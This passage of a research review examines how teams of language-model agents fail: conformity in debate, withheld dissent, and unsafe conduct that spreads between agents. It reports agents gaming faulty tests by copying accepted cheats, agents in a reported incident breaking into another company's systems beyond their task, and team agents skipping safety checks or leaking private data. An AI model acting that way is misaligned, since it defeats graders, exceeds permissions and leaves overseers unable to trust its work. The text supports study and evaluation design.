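The gap in premature consensus, found in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones, is more informative, but the two groups were labelled differently. The labelling model was asked to explain the failure in failed discussions, but was not told the outcome of successful ones. A model told that a group was wrong may be more likely to label its agreement premature. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 304 discussions in matched pairs, one right and one wrong on the same question, with the outcome hidden throughout. Premature consensus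 appeared in 134 of them, split almost evenly between those that ended right and those that ended wrong. Much of the original gap is therefore probably due to the labelling and to differences in the questions. Agreeing before anyone has checked the evidence is risky, but on these figures it does not reliably predict a wrong answer.

Labelled errors peaked in the second round, when their type shifted from faulty reasoning towards faulty agreement. Part of this shift is due to the procedure, since agents cannot follow their peers until they have seen their answers. Agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result after a premature consensus as in discussions of similar length without one. Their stated confidence rose more in discussions that ended with a wrong answer (10.5 points) than in those that ended with a right one (5.5 points), so it is a poor signal for when to stop a discussion.

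The researchers ran many set-ups on the same questions, so they could also estimate the effect of each design choice. Access to retrieved documents had by far the largest effect. On questions that require facts from several documents, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. A correct minority persuaded a wrong majority in 7.9% of discussions with three agents and 2.5% with seven. The share of discussions in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4% to 17.7%.

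Pitre and colleagues trained an early-warning model to predict errors one round ahead. It uses only the pattern of answers and stated confidence, such as how evenly the group is split and who has switched, not the text of the messages. For premature consensus, it caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. It classified 66% of discussions correctly, compared with 56% for a rule that never warns. It did better at predicting whether a group would fail to recover after an agent abstained, classifying 89% correctly, compared with 69% for the same rule. A warning of premature consensus does not mean the answer will be wrong, since about half of those discussions ended with the right answer. The researchers did not test whether acting on the warnings improves the answers.

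### How often discussion rescues a wrong majority

A fairer measure of recovery starts from the first-round majority. In 20.7% of all discussions, Pitre and colleagues found that a wrong majority became right, and in 40.6% it stayed wrong. Discussion therefore corrected 20.7/61.3, or about a third, of the wrong majorities. A right majority became wrong in 3.6% of discussions and stayed right in 35.0%, so discussion spoiled about one in eleven of the right majorities. The same calculation for each set of questions gives:

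| Questions | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 61% | 5% |
| Several documents (HotpotQA) | 42% | 12% |
| General knowledge | 29% | 3% |
| Several documents (MuSiQue) | 21% | 8% |
| Finance | 20% | 5% |
| Ethics | 11% | 17% |
| All | 34% | 9% |

Ethics questions are the exception. Most first-round majorities were right, but discussion lowered the share of right answers from 70.5% to 61.5%. A likely reason is that a lone dissenter on a moral question has no document or calculation to point to.

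Across all questions, the share of right answers rose from 38.7% to 55.8%. Persuasion by peers cannot explain all of that gain. In only 5.8% of discussions did a wrong majority become right when a minority had been correct from the start, so in most discussions where a wrong majority became right, no agent seems to have had the right answer at first. Some agents gave no answer in the first round and supplied one later, and others may have corrected themselves on a second look, as GPT-4o often did for Hao and colleagues. The medical result looks like especially weak evidence of persuasion, because 93% of first-round majorities there counted as wrong, far more than these models' final accuracy would suggest. If each set-up counts equally, leaving out medicine lowers the share of wrong majorities corrected from 34% to about 27%.

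### Debate against a vote

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) is the best-known evidence that discussion can do harm. The researchers formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on each team's first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. After debate, accuracy on commonsense questions fell in all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. It fell in seven teams on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was from 40% to 28% on MMLU, in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents. A team with one agent from each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test.

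Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, but the changes on commonsense questions are too consistent in direction to dismiss. When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The experiment had no run in which agents reconsidered alone, so it doesn't show how many of those changes were due to peers. All three models were small and date from 2023 or 2024.

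Newer comparisons mostly find that debate and voting perform about equally well. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models and had both methods generate the same number of answers. Across four tests, a single answer averaged 80.4%, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, and a vote over nine separate answers averaged 84.8%. In debate, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by 7.6% to 4.0%. Voting matched debate's gain over a single answer without any exchange between agents, while debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, largely because agents had to reread one another's messages.

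A technical fault can also make debate look worse than it is. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, some transcripts exceeded the context limit set for the model, so agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 percentage points. When the researchers reran the affected cases with a higher limit, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

Batra and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy over the initial vote by about one percentage point with two of their three models, and brought no clear gain with the third. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after solo reconsideration. A person who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often, even though overall accuracy had not fallen.

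*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theory for the near-ties. It models debate as a martingale, a process in which agents may change their answers but the expected accuracy after a round equals the accuracy before it. Repeated runs of single debate rounds on logic questions roughly matched this prediction. Over five rounds among Qwen2.5-7B agents, average accuracy stayed near 80% on medical questions and rose slightly on commonsense ones, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, which does not seem to fit the model. None of these comparisons included a leading model of late 2026.

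### Why agents give way

The number of peers giving the right answer strongly affects whether an agent gives it too. Wynn and colleagues found that agents abandoned right answers most often when no other agent agreed with them. In a controlled test by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o saw four peer answers chosen by the researchers. It was right 5.6% of the time when none of the peers was, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If agents had judged the answers purely on merit, one correct peer should have helped much more.

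Models are more likely to accept a peer's wrong answer when the peer argues for it, even if the argument is bad. On questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, it accepted a single peer's wrong answer in 64% of cases when the peer gave no reason, and in 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. Two newer models accepted the wrong answer less often, but the false explanation still raised their rates from 20% to 37% and from 23% to 54%. The peers' identity can also affect whether a model accepts their answer, even when their words are identical.

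Agents may decide to change their answer before they write an explanation for the change. Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read their peers' messages and forced an immediate answer. When agents went on to change their answer in debate, the forced answer already matched the final one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. When they changed it after reconsidering alone, the figure was 13% to 35%. Asking agents to reason before they switch may therefore lead them to justify the switch without checking whether it is right.

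A group can also lose a right answer because its holder does not state it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which almost every agent is wrong. An agent with the right answer states the majority's answer instead with probability *c*, and then also adopts it privately with probability *a*. If the agent speaks up, its dissent leads others to reconsider, although it may itself be talked out of the right answer. The net gain from speaking up is *γ*. The correct minority grows from round to round if

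(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the minority grows by 16% per round at first. If they withhold it 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17%.

The researchers estimated these rates in nine language models by comparing what each agent told the group with its answer to a separate, private question. The more a team's withholding of dissent exceeded its limit, the less the team gained from discussion. This pattern held on two of three further benchmarks and was unclear on the third. When the researchers forced agents to withhold all dissent, the gain almost vanished. Forcing agents to voice all dissent helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

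Models that reason before answering voiced dissent more often, but they also switched privately to the majority's answer more often. They gained more from discussion with reasoning turned off. The private answers are only responses to another prompt, so they may not reveal what a model believes, but they help distinguish failing to voice dissent from switching to the majority's answer, and these two problems call for different remedies.

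Repetition can create false confidence even when every agent weighs evidence sensibly. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and a misleading clue makes the wrong one three times as likely as the right one. An agent that counts the clue once gives the wrong answer a probability of 75%. If two partners repeat the clue and the agent treats each message as new evidence, it counts the clue three times. The odds then become 3³ = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

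*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in simulated search agents that were not language models. Agents that shared their beliefs at every step often converged confidently on the wrong location, and measures of their agreement did not reveal the error. Agents that sent a message only after their uncertainty had changed by a set amount sent over 98% fewer messages and confidently agreed on a wrong location least often.

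### When a vote is not enough

Voting cannot combine facts that different agents hold. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers, X and Y. All four know the same two points in favour of X, and each also knows a different point in favour of Y. Each agent sees two points for X and one for Y, so all four vote for X, even though together they know four points for Y and only two for X.

Mansuri and colleagues mainly tested teams on what psychologists call hidden profiles, tasks in which the group must combine clues that members hold privately to find the right answer. Teams almost never succeeded unless they shared enough of these clues. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive clues more often than the reasoning models, which tended to pass on evidence for their own answers. The reasoning models made better use of the evidence once it was shared, but GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, gained more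 from discussion.

Agents may also notice different things in the same material. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in another model's work. A judge that always sided with the correct partner would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Debates that aimed at consensus missed much of this possible improvement. They tended to score near the average of the two partners because the stronger one gave up correct judgements to agree.

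Hao and colleagues found further evidence that discussion can help. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents that started wrong switched to it about 9 percentage points more often than agents that started right switched to a wrong one, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. But 49% of the wrong agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no correct peer to learn from.

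### Remedies that fit the cause

A group can fall back on its agents' independent first answers. Most of the systems above already collect these answers but then replace them with the final ones. Software could store them, compare the final decision with the initial vote and flag any group that changed its answer without new evidence. It could also stop the discussion early. In ten mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and then stayed level through round five. In the twelve-round runs by Batra and colleagues, agents became less independent as the discussion went on.

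Telling agents to think for themselves is not always enough to protect dissent. Mansuri and colleagues reduced withholding by telling agents to answer honestly, and teams gained more from discussion. But Wynn and colleagues found that telling agents they would be rewarded only for correct answers did not reduce harmful changes. Hao and colleagues gave the agents most likely to switch a prompt encouraging independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. It seems more useful to tell agents to state a differing answer than to tell them to stick to it.

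Someone or something still has to judge whether the dissenter is right, which requires evidence from outside the conversation. The best support for using such evidence is the effect of retrieval that Pitre and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues built a check into the debate. Agents had to support their claims with quotations, which software compared word for word with the source. They also had to add points their partner had missed and look for flaws in their own claims. On average, this beat both the stronger partner alone and voting with the same number of tokens. Because the design changed several things at once, the gain can't be credited to the quotation check alone. The check also confirms only that a quoted passage appears in the source.

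Mixing models helps correct errors that copies of one model share. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But mixed teams of three scored 1.04 percentage points lower when they debated than when the same models only voted, so most of the benefit came from having different voters. A weaker model can also make a stronger one less accurate, as happened in some of the teams that Wynn and colleagues tested. Giving copies of one model different personalities does not replace mixing models. With three almost identical personalities, accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on three of the tests, and making the personalities as different as possible recovered only part of the loss.

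## How agents pick up unsafe conduct from one another

An agent can pick up bad behavior from its partners without adopting a false belief. Suppose the hospital requires its agents to ask the ward before they cancel an order, and B skips this on a busy morning. D may then skip it too, because B's work is in its context as an example. If the ordering software marks B's cancellation "approved", D may conclude that the hospital no longer enforces the rule. Or each agent may leave it to the others to ask the ward, so that none of them does, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A test for error cascades or conformity could miss all three cases, because no agent has adopted a false claim or given up an answer.

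### Cheating on a faulty test

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether it spreads. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code tailored to particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rule against tailored code to make the faulty test pass.

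Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 agents that shared a record of earlier submissions. Software marked a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

That comparison probably overstates the effect. The cheats came from live teammates working on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead others to cheat even if they don't see the first cheat. When Vaid planted the record instead, cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one. It rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where the record included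 an accepted cheat.

The 44% is much higher than the solo rate of 7%, and Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence and no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. So a large part of the increase came from what the instructions said about grading, before any agent had seen a colleague cheat.

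### What rejecting the cheat changed

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different verdicts. Nearly all copied it when it was marked accepted, and most did even when it was marked rejected. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. A rejected cheat still contains code that passes the test, and no honest program could pass it. Deleting the cheat might work better than labelling it, but Vaid did not test that.

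Warnings from honest agents helped most when nobody had accepted the cheat yet. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 (64%) to 18 of 84 (21%). When the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The habit partly carried over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again in 70% of cases, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty, even though the second record was empty for both groups. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The tendency seems to depend mostly on the earlier conversation remaining in context. Because the second problem was also a programming task with a faulty test, these results do not show that cheating carries over to unrelated work.

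### Spread through a network

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without verdicts. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later when the honest agents posted no warnings. When they did post warnings, the final share was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others.

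The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of influence than the planted records are. Only six of the 191 live agents in the network, about 3%, were neighbours of the planted cheater, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round cannot have copied it. Some may have reacted to honest code that failed. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. An agent with cheating neighbours is therefore also likely to be working on a problem where agents tend to cheat.

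How far cheating spreads also depends on how many honest solutions there are to copy. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, modelled agents that each read *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let *θ* be the probability that an agent adopts a cheat when exactly one of the *k* submissions is a cheat, and *u* the probability that it passes honestly when none is. If a small share *x* of passing submissions are cheats, an agent reads one with probability of about *kx*. Each attempt then adds about *kxθ* cheats and *u* honest solutions, so the next share is about

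*x* × *kθ*/*u*

Cheating grows if *kθ*/*u* is greater than 1. With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, this factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 on a task that agents usually solve and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 on a hard one. Honest programs could never pass Vaid's faulty tests, so those problems are close to a worst case.

Hu and colleagues trained small open models until they cheated, then gave other agents the code those models wrote for different tasks as reference material. With ten submissions from one of these models as reference, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of the cases where it failed at first and could try again, so a test that stops after one attempt can miss the behaviour. A low rate may also mean that a model lacks the skill to make the cheat work.

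### One agent compared with an organisation

Teams can also behave worse than single agents when no one has planted a bad example. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a model working alone with a team of its copies that had different roles and a common goal. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals in scenarios based on US enforcement cases, such as one over discriminatory lending, and two involved writing software. One program recommended news and could get more views by promoting misinformation. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a limited budget.

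With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. A judge model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of that gap came from refusals, which counted as perfectly ethical and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave team proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and single-agent proposals 0.72.

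The logs contain evidence for two explanations. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical limits tended to be lost when managers did not write them into a task. Second, agents failed to correct one another. Some consultants stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns, and some software reviewers approved work after only running the existing tests.

The gap depends on the model and the task. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost closed for the proposals and the sepsis program but did not shrink for the recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

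### Leaving the check to others

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap, using the same kinds of task and five Claude models. In the software teams, a manager gave separate parts of the program to eight coding agents. The sepsis program had to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95% of cases, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

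Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others, so a model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on the other.

To trace responsibility, a judge model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. The judge also recorded whether agents left a repair to someone else or argued that none was needed, and it had to quote evidence. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours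 account for 84% of the gap. On the recommender, they account for only 16%, which is not statistically significant.

Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but not yet for the recommender. Even the 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers observed which agents ran tests rather than assigning them to do so. The judge also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels.

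Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the gain in safety score over the original team, in percentage points, with a single agent for comparison:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

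The safety lead was a coding agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Before dividing the work, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out requirements for the whole system. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, though with Opus 4.6 the recommender still scored 8 points below a single agent's version.

Reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. This fits the explanation, since agents can easily leave a shared duty to others.

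### A test with a scripted colleague

An evaluator can combine these designs to test almost any rule. In the hospital, the agent under test could be B, working with a colleague, C, whose messages the evaluator has written in advance. The evaluator assigns each run at random to one of these conditions:

| Condition | What B sees | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The task and the rule to ask the ward | How often B breaks the rule anyway |
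| Approval policy only | A note that the software approves all cancellations | Whether the policy alone changes B's conduct |
| Honest colleague | C asks the ward, then cancels | The effect of having a colleague |
| Violation without a verdict | C cancels without asking | Copying |
| Violation with a verdict | The same, marked "approved" or "rejected" | The effect of acceptance |
| Unsigned example | C's steps in a note with no name | Whether B needs a colleague or only a method |

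B then gets an unrelated task, such as issuing a refund, with its own rule and a clean record. Running the task both in the same conversation and with a fresh agent shows whether the unsafe conduct carries over and whether clearing the context stops it.

The solo runs are needed because copies of a model often act alike without influencing one another. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code. The scripted violation should also be taken from a real run. In one of Vaid's tests, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written.

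To test diffusion of responsibility, the evaluator can keep C's conduct honest and vary only how many agents can ask the ward. The evaluator needs to report both how often each agent asks and how often at least one agent on the team does. Suppose B asks in 80% of runs when it works alone, but each agent in a team of three asks in only 40%, independently of the others. At least one agent still asks in 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% of runs. If each agent's rate falls to 20%, the team's rate falls to 49%.

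### Influence or a changed reading of the rules

An agent that sees others tolerate a violation may reasonably infer that the rule no longer applies. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found signs of such inferences in twelve models acting as purchasing assistants. A regulation required an environmental certificate for large purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. When fines were small and unlikely, news that a peer had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. If the model had simply copied its peer, compliance would have fallen, since the peer had broken the rule. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two models.

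Agents also copy behaviour that has nothing to do with the rules. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents joined a simulated community with one enforced norm, such as adding a smiley to each message. They also picked up other members' quirks, such as writing in lower case, even when they had described the norm correctly.

Agents in Vaid's experiments often copied a cheat even when it did not come from a colleague. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat shown under a teammate's name, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it was shown as their own earlier attempt. Many agents said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted, though Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause.

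Outside experiments, agents may also seek out bad examples because they are already inclined to cheat. In August 2026, OpenAI described how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent recognised that this was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted the company. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the others' message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may therefore have used their peers' example more to justify cheating than as a reason to start.

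In the most useful control, the evaluator would tell the agent, after the violation, that the rule still applies and the approval was a mistake. The evaluator would do this with both the colleague's example and the unsigned one, and would check that the message is clear by asking a separate copy of the agent whether the rule applies. If violations fall to the solo rate, the agent had probably misread the rule. If they stay high only with the colleague's example, the colleague's conduct influenced the agent. If they stay high with both, the agent is mainly using a method that works. Vaid's audit line came close to this control, and 68% of agents still cheated after it, so a misreading of the rules is unlikely to explain all the copying.

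## When treating partners differently is unfair

Besides copying a colleague's cheating, agents may treat a partner differently because of who it is. In the hospital example, agents C and D ignored a correction from E, the wholesaler's agent, but would have acted on the same words from an agent of their own model family. Whether that is unfair depends on what else differed between the two senders.

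### What has to be equal

Aristotle's rule was to "treat like cases as like". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) points out, this rule is empty until someone states which features make two cases alike. For partners that exchange messages with an agent, four features matter:

- **Content.** Both partners send the same message with the same evidence.
- **Permissions.** Both have the same rights to see data and give instructions.
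- **Known reliability.** The agent has equally good grounds to expect each partner to be right on the subject.
- **Needs.** Both need the same things from the exchange, such as a reply by noon or an explanation of a technical term.

Unequal treatment occurs when all four match and the agent still tends to treat one partner worse. If one of the four differs, the agent may treat the partners differently, but only as far as that difference warrants.

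The words "tends to" matter because a model's output varies by chance. Suppose C acts on 60% of corrections, whoever sends them. Two identical corrections from different partners will then get different responses 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. This makes C unreliable, but it does not favour anyone. *Discrimination*, Sangiuliano's entry in the same encyclopedia, gives the similar case of an employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory.

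Sangiuliano starts from a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantage because of a trait. "Because" can refer to the motive behind an act or to its cause. The causal reading suits agents better, since evaluators cannot inspect an agent's motives and its written reasoning may leave out the real cause. The usual causal test is whether the victim would have fared better without the trait. An identity swap, which changes only the partner's stated identity, applies this test to agents. It works even if the hospital deals with only one outside agent, because it compares how E is treated under its own name and under another.

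The test result depends on what the evaluator holds constant. Suppose the hospital's software lets only agents of its own model family reopen orders. If the evaluator changes E's label but not its permissions, C refuses E both times and passes the test. If the permissions change with the label, C fails. It makes sense to keep permissions fixed when judging C and to ask the hospital separately to justify its rule.

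A rule can also disadvantage some partners without mentioning their identity. Sangiuliano's example is an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, which affects more women than men. An agent might discard every message over 200 words and lose most corrections from a model that writes at length. An identity swap would miss this because it uses the same text in both runs. An evaluator can find such rules by sending the same facts in each model's usual style.

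### Five forms of unequal treatment

Suppose a second wholesaler's agent, F, runs on the hospital's model family and matches E in all four features. The hospital's agents could still treat E worse in several ways:

| What differs | Example | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in claims | C accepts a stock count from F but demands proof from E | Wards that wait for the proof |
| Action on corrections | C restores an order when F reports a mistake, but not when E does | Patients who need the saline |
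| Completeness of information | A tells F the delivery deadline but not E | The ward, if the bags arrive late |
| Protection of private data | A removes a patient's name from a note to F but leaves it in the same note to E | The patient |
| Explanation and courtesy | B explains a refusal to F but sends E a bare "no" | The wholesaler, which cannot correct its request |

The difference in the privacy row is unfair to the patient, even though E appears to benefit because it receives more information. An evaluator therefore has to ask who loses from a difference, not just which partner received less.

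*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) borrows two ideas from organisational psychology: interpersonal fairness, which is respectful treatment, and informational fairness, which is a clear, honest and adequate explanation. In one example, an agent coordinating disaster relief asks for 70% of the supplies for its zone, and its partner refuses because the first agent gave no reason. The agent asks again, politely, and mentions that critical cases rose by 4% overnight. The partner accepts. But the second message contains new evidence as well as a better tone, so the partner had a good reason to respond differently. A test of the effect of courtesy would have to keep the evidence the same in both messages.

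### The argument in three steps

The case against unequal treatment runs as follows:

1. An agent should treat like cases alike.
2. When two partners match in content, permissions, known reliability and needs, a different label does not make their cases unlike.
3. An agent that treats them differently because of the label is therefore at fault.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers see the first step as a rule of rationality, since treating equal cases differently without sufficient reason is inconsistent. Others see it as a rule of justice, which requires a justification that the affected parties could accept. The rule of rationality is enough for this argument, and it applies even when there is no victim.

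The second step is more open to dispute. The name of E's manufacturer has no effect on whether ward 3 asked for a reserve, which supports the step. Still, acting on a label may serve someone's interests. Sangiuliano describes a restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of a certain race because racist customers would stay away. Race then affects profits, but the refusal still seems discriminatory. A developer might likewise profit if its agents favoured one another, but that would be no reason to think a rival's recall notice was false.

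### If software has no interests

People can lose when agents treat one another unequally, so the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can wrong a piece of software. That is in doubt because many accounts of wrongful discrimination appeal to harm or disrespect, and E may have no wellbeing to harm and no moral status to disrespect. Binkyte accepts that agents have no experiences and treats fairness as a property of their behaviour. Anthropic leaves open whether its Claude models have some kind of moral status.

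The first people at risk are the agents' principals. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that someone entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent. The agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises its principal's. Their argument concerns access to websites, but it also applies to the hospital case. If the wholesaler's contract lets it dispute a cancellation, C disregards that right when it ignores E.

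When an agent is at a disadvantage, the person it represents can lose money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for 69 employees, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models negotiated better prices and that people with weaker ones did not notice they were losing out. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer markets, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. Neither result shows unequal treatment, since a weaker agent may simply bargain badly.

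A team that discounts some partners can also lose good corrections. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that the effect of a correct answer on a model depended on the group label of the peer that gave it. Here the harm falls on the team that ignores the correction, as it fell on the hospital when its saline failed to arrive.

Treating partners differently can also harm third parties. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave models the same private data and privacy policy but varied the description of the recipient. Some models, but not all, disclosed more when the recipient was described as an AI agent than as a human user. The same researchers' earlier benchmark, *AgentLeak* (2026), found a leak rate of 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. This is weaker evidence of unequal treatment because it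 compares different channels rather than the same message sent to different partners.

Ignoring a partner sometimes harms nobody. If a nurse happens to phone the wholesaler, the saline arrives even though C ignored E. C is still at fault, because it will probably do the same when nobody phones. Evaluators should therefore count the conduct as well as the harm.

### Labels that carry evidence

A label may also be informative. In *Statistical Discrimination*, Lever (2016) uses the term for treating individuals according to statistical inferences about their group. One of Lever's examples is an employer who rejects female applicants young enough to have children, expecting them to take maternity leave one day. Labels may be more informative about agents than about people, since copies of one model share many weaknesses. If a model often confuses dates, it is sensible to check the dates that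 any copy of it sends.

This objection is correct, but it is compatible with the definition. Good evidence about the model a partner runs on is part of that partner's known reliability, so the two cases are no longer alike. The model label also matters less as the partner builds its own record. Suppose corrections from model X have been right 80% of the time and those from model Y 60%, and C gives each figure the weight of ten observations. For partners without a record, C's estimates differ by 20 percentage points. If E, which runs on model Y, has been right in 95 of 100 cases, C's estimate for E becomes (6 + 95)/110, or about 92%. A partner on model X with the same record gets (8 + 95)/110, or about 94%, a difference of less than two points.

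If a partner is right 60% of the time, an agent should check the partner's messages with the ward rather than ignore them, even without a record. It should give even less weight to labels that appear only in the text of a message, since any sender can claim to be any model.

Using a generalisation is not always wrong. Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that a failure to treat people as individuals doesn't adequately explain what makes stereotyping wrong. An agent goes wrong if it relies on a generalisation without evidence, gives one too much weight, or keeps using one when better evidence is available. Favouring its own model family is especially hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A correction from another family may therefore deserve more weight, other things being equal.

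### When people come first

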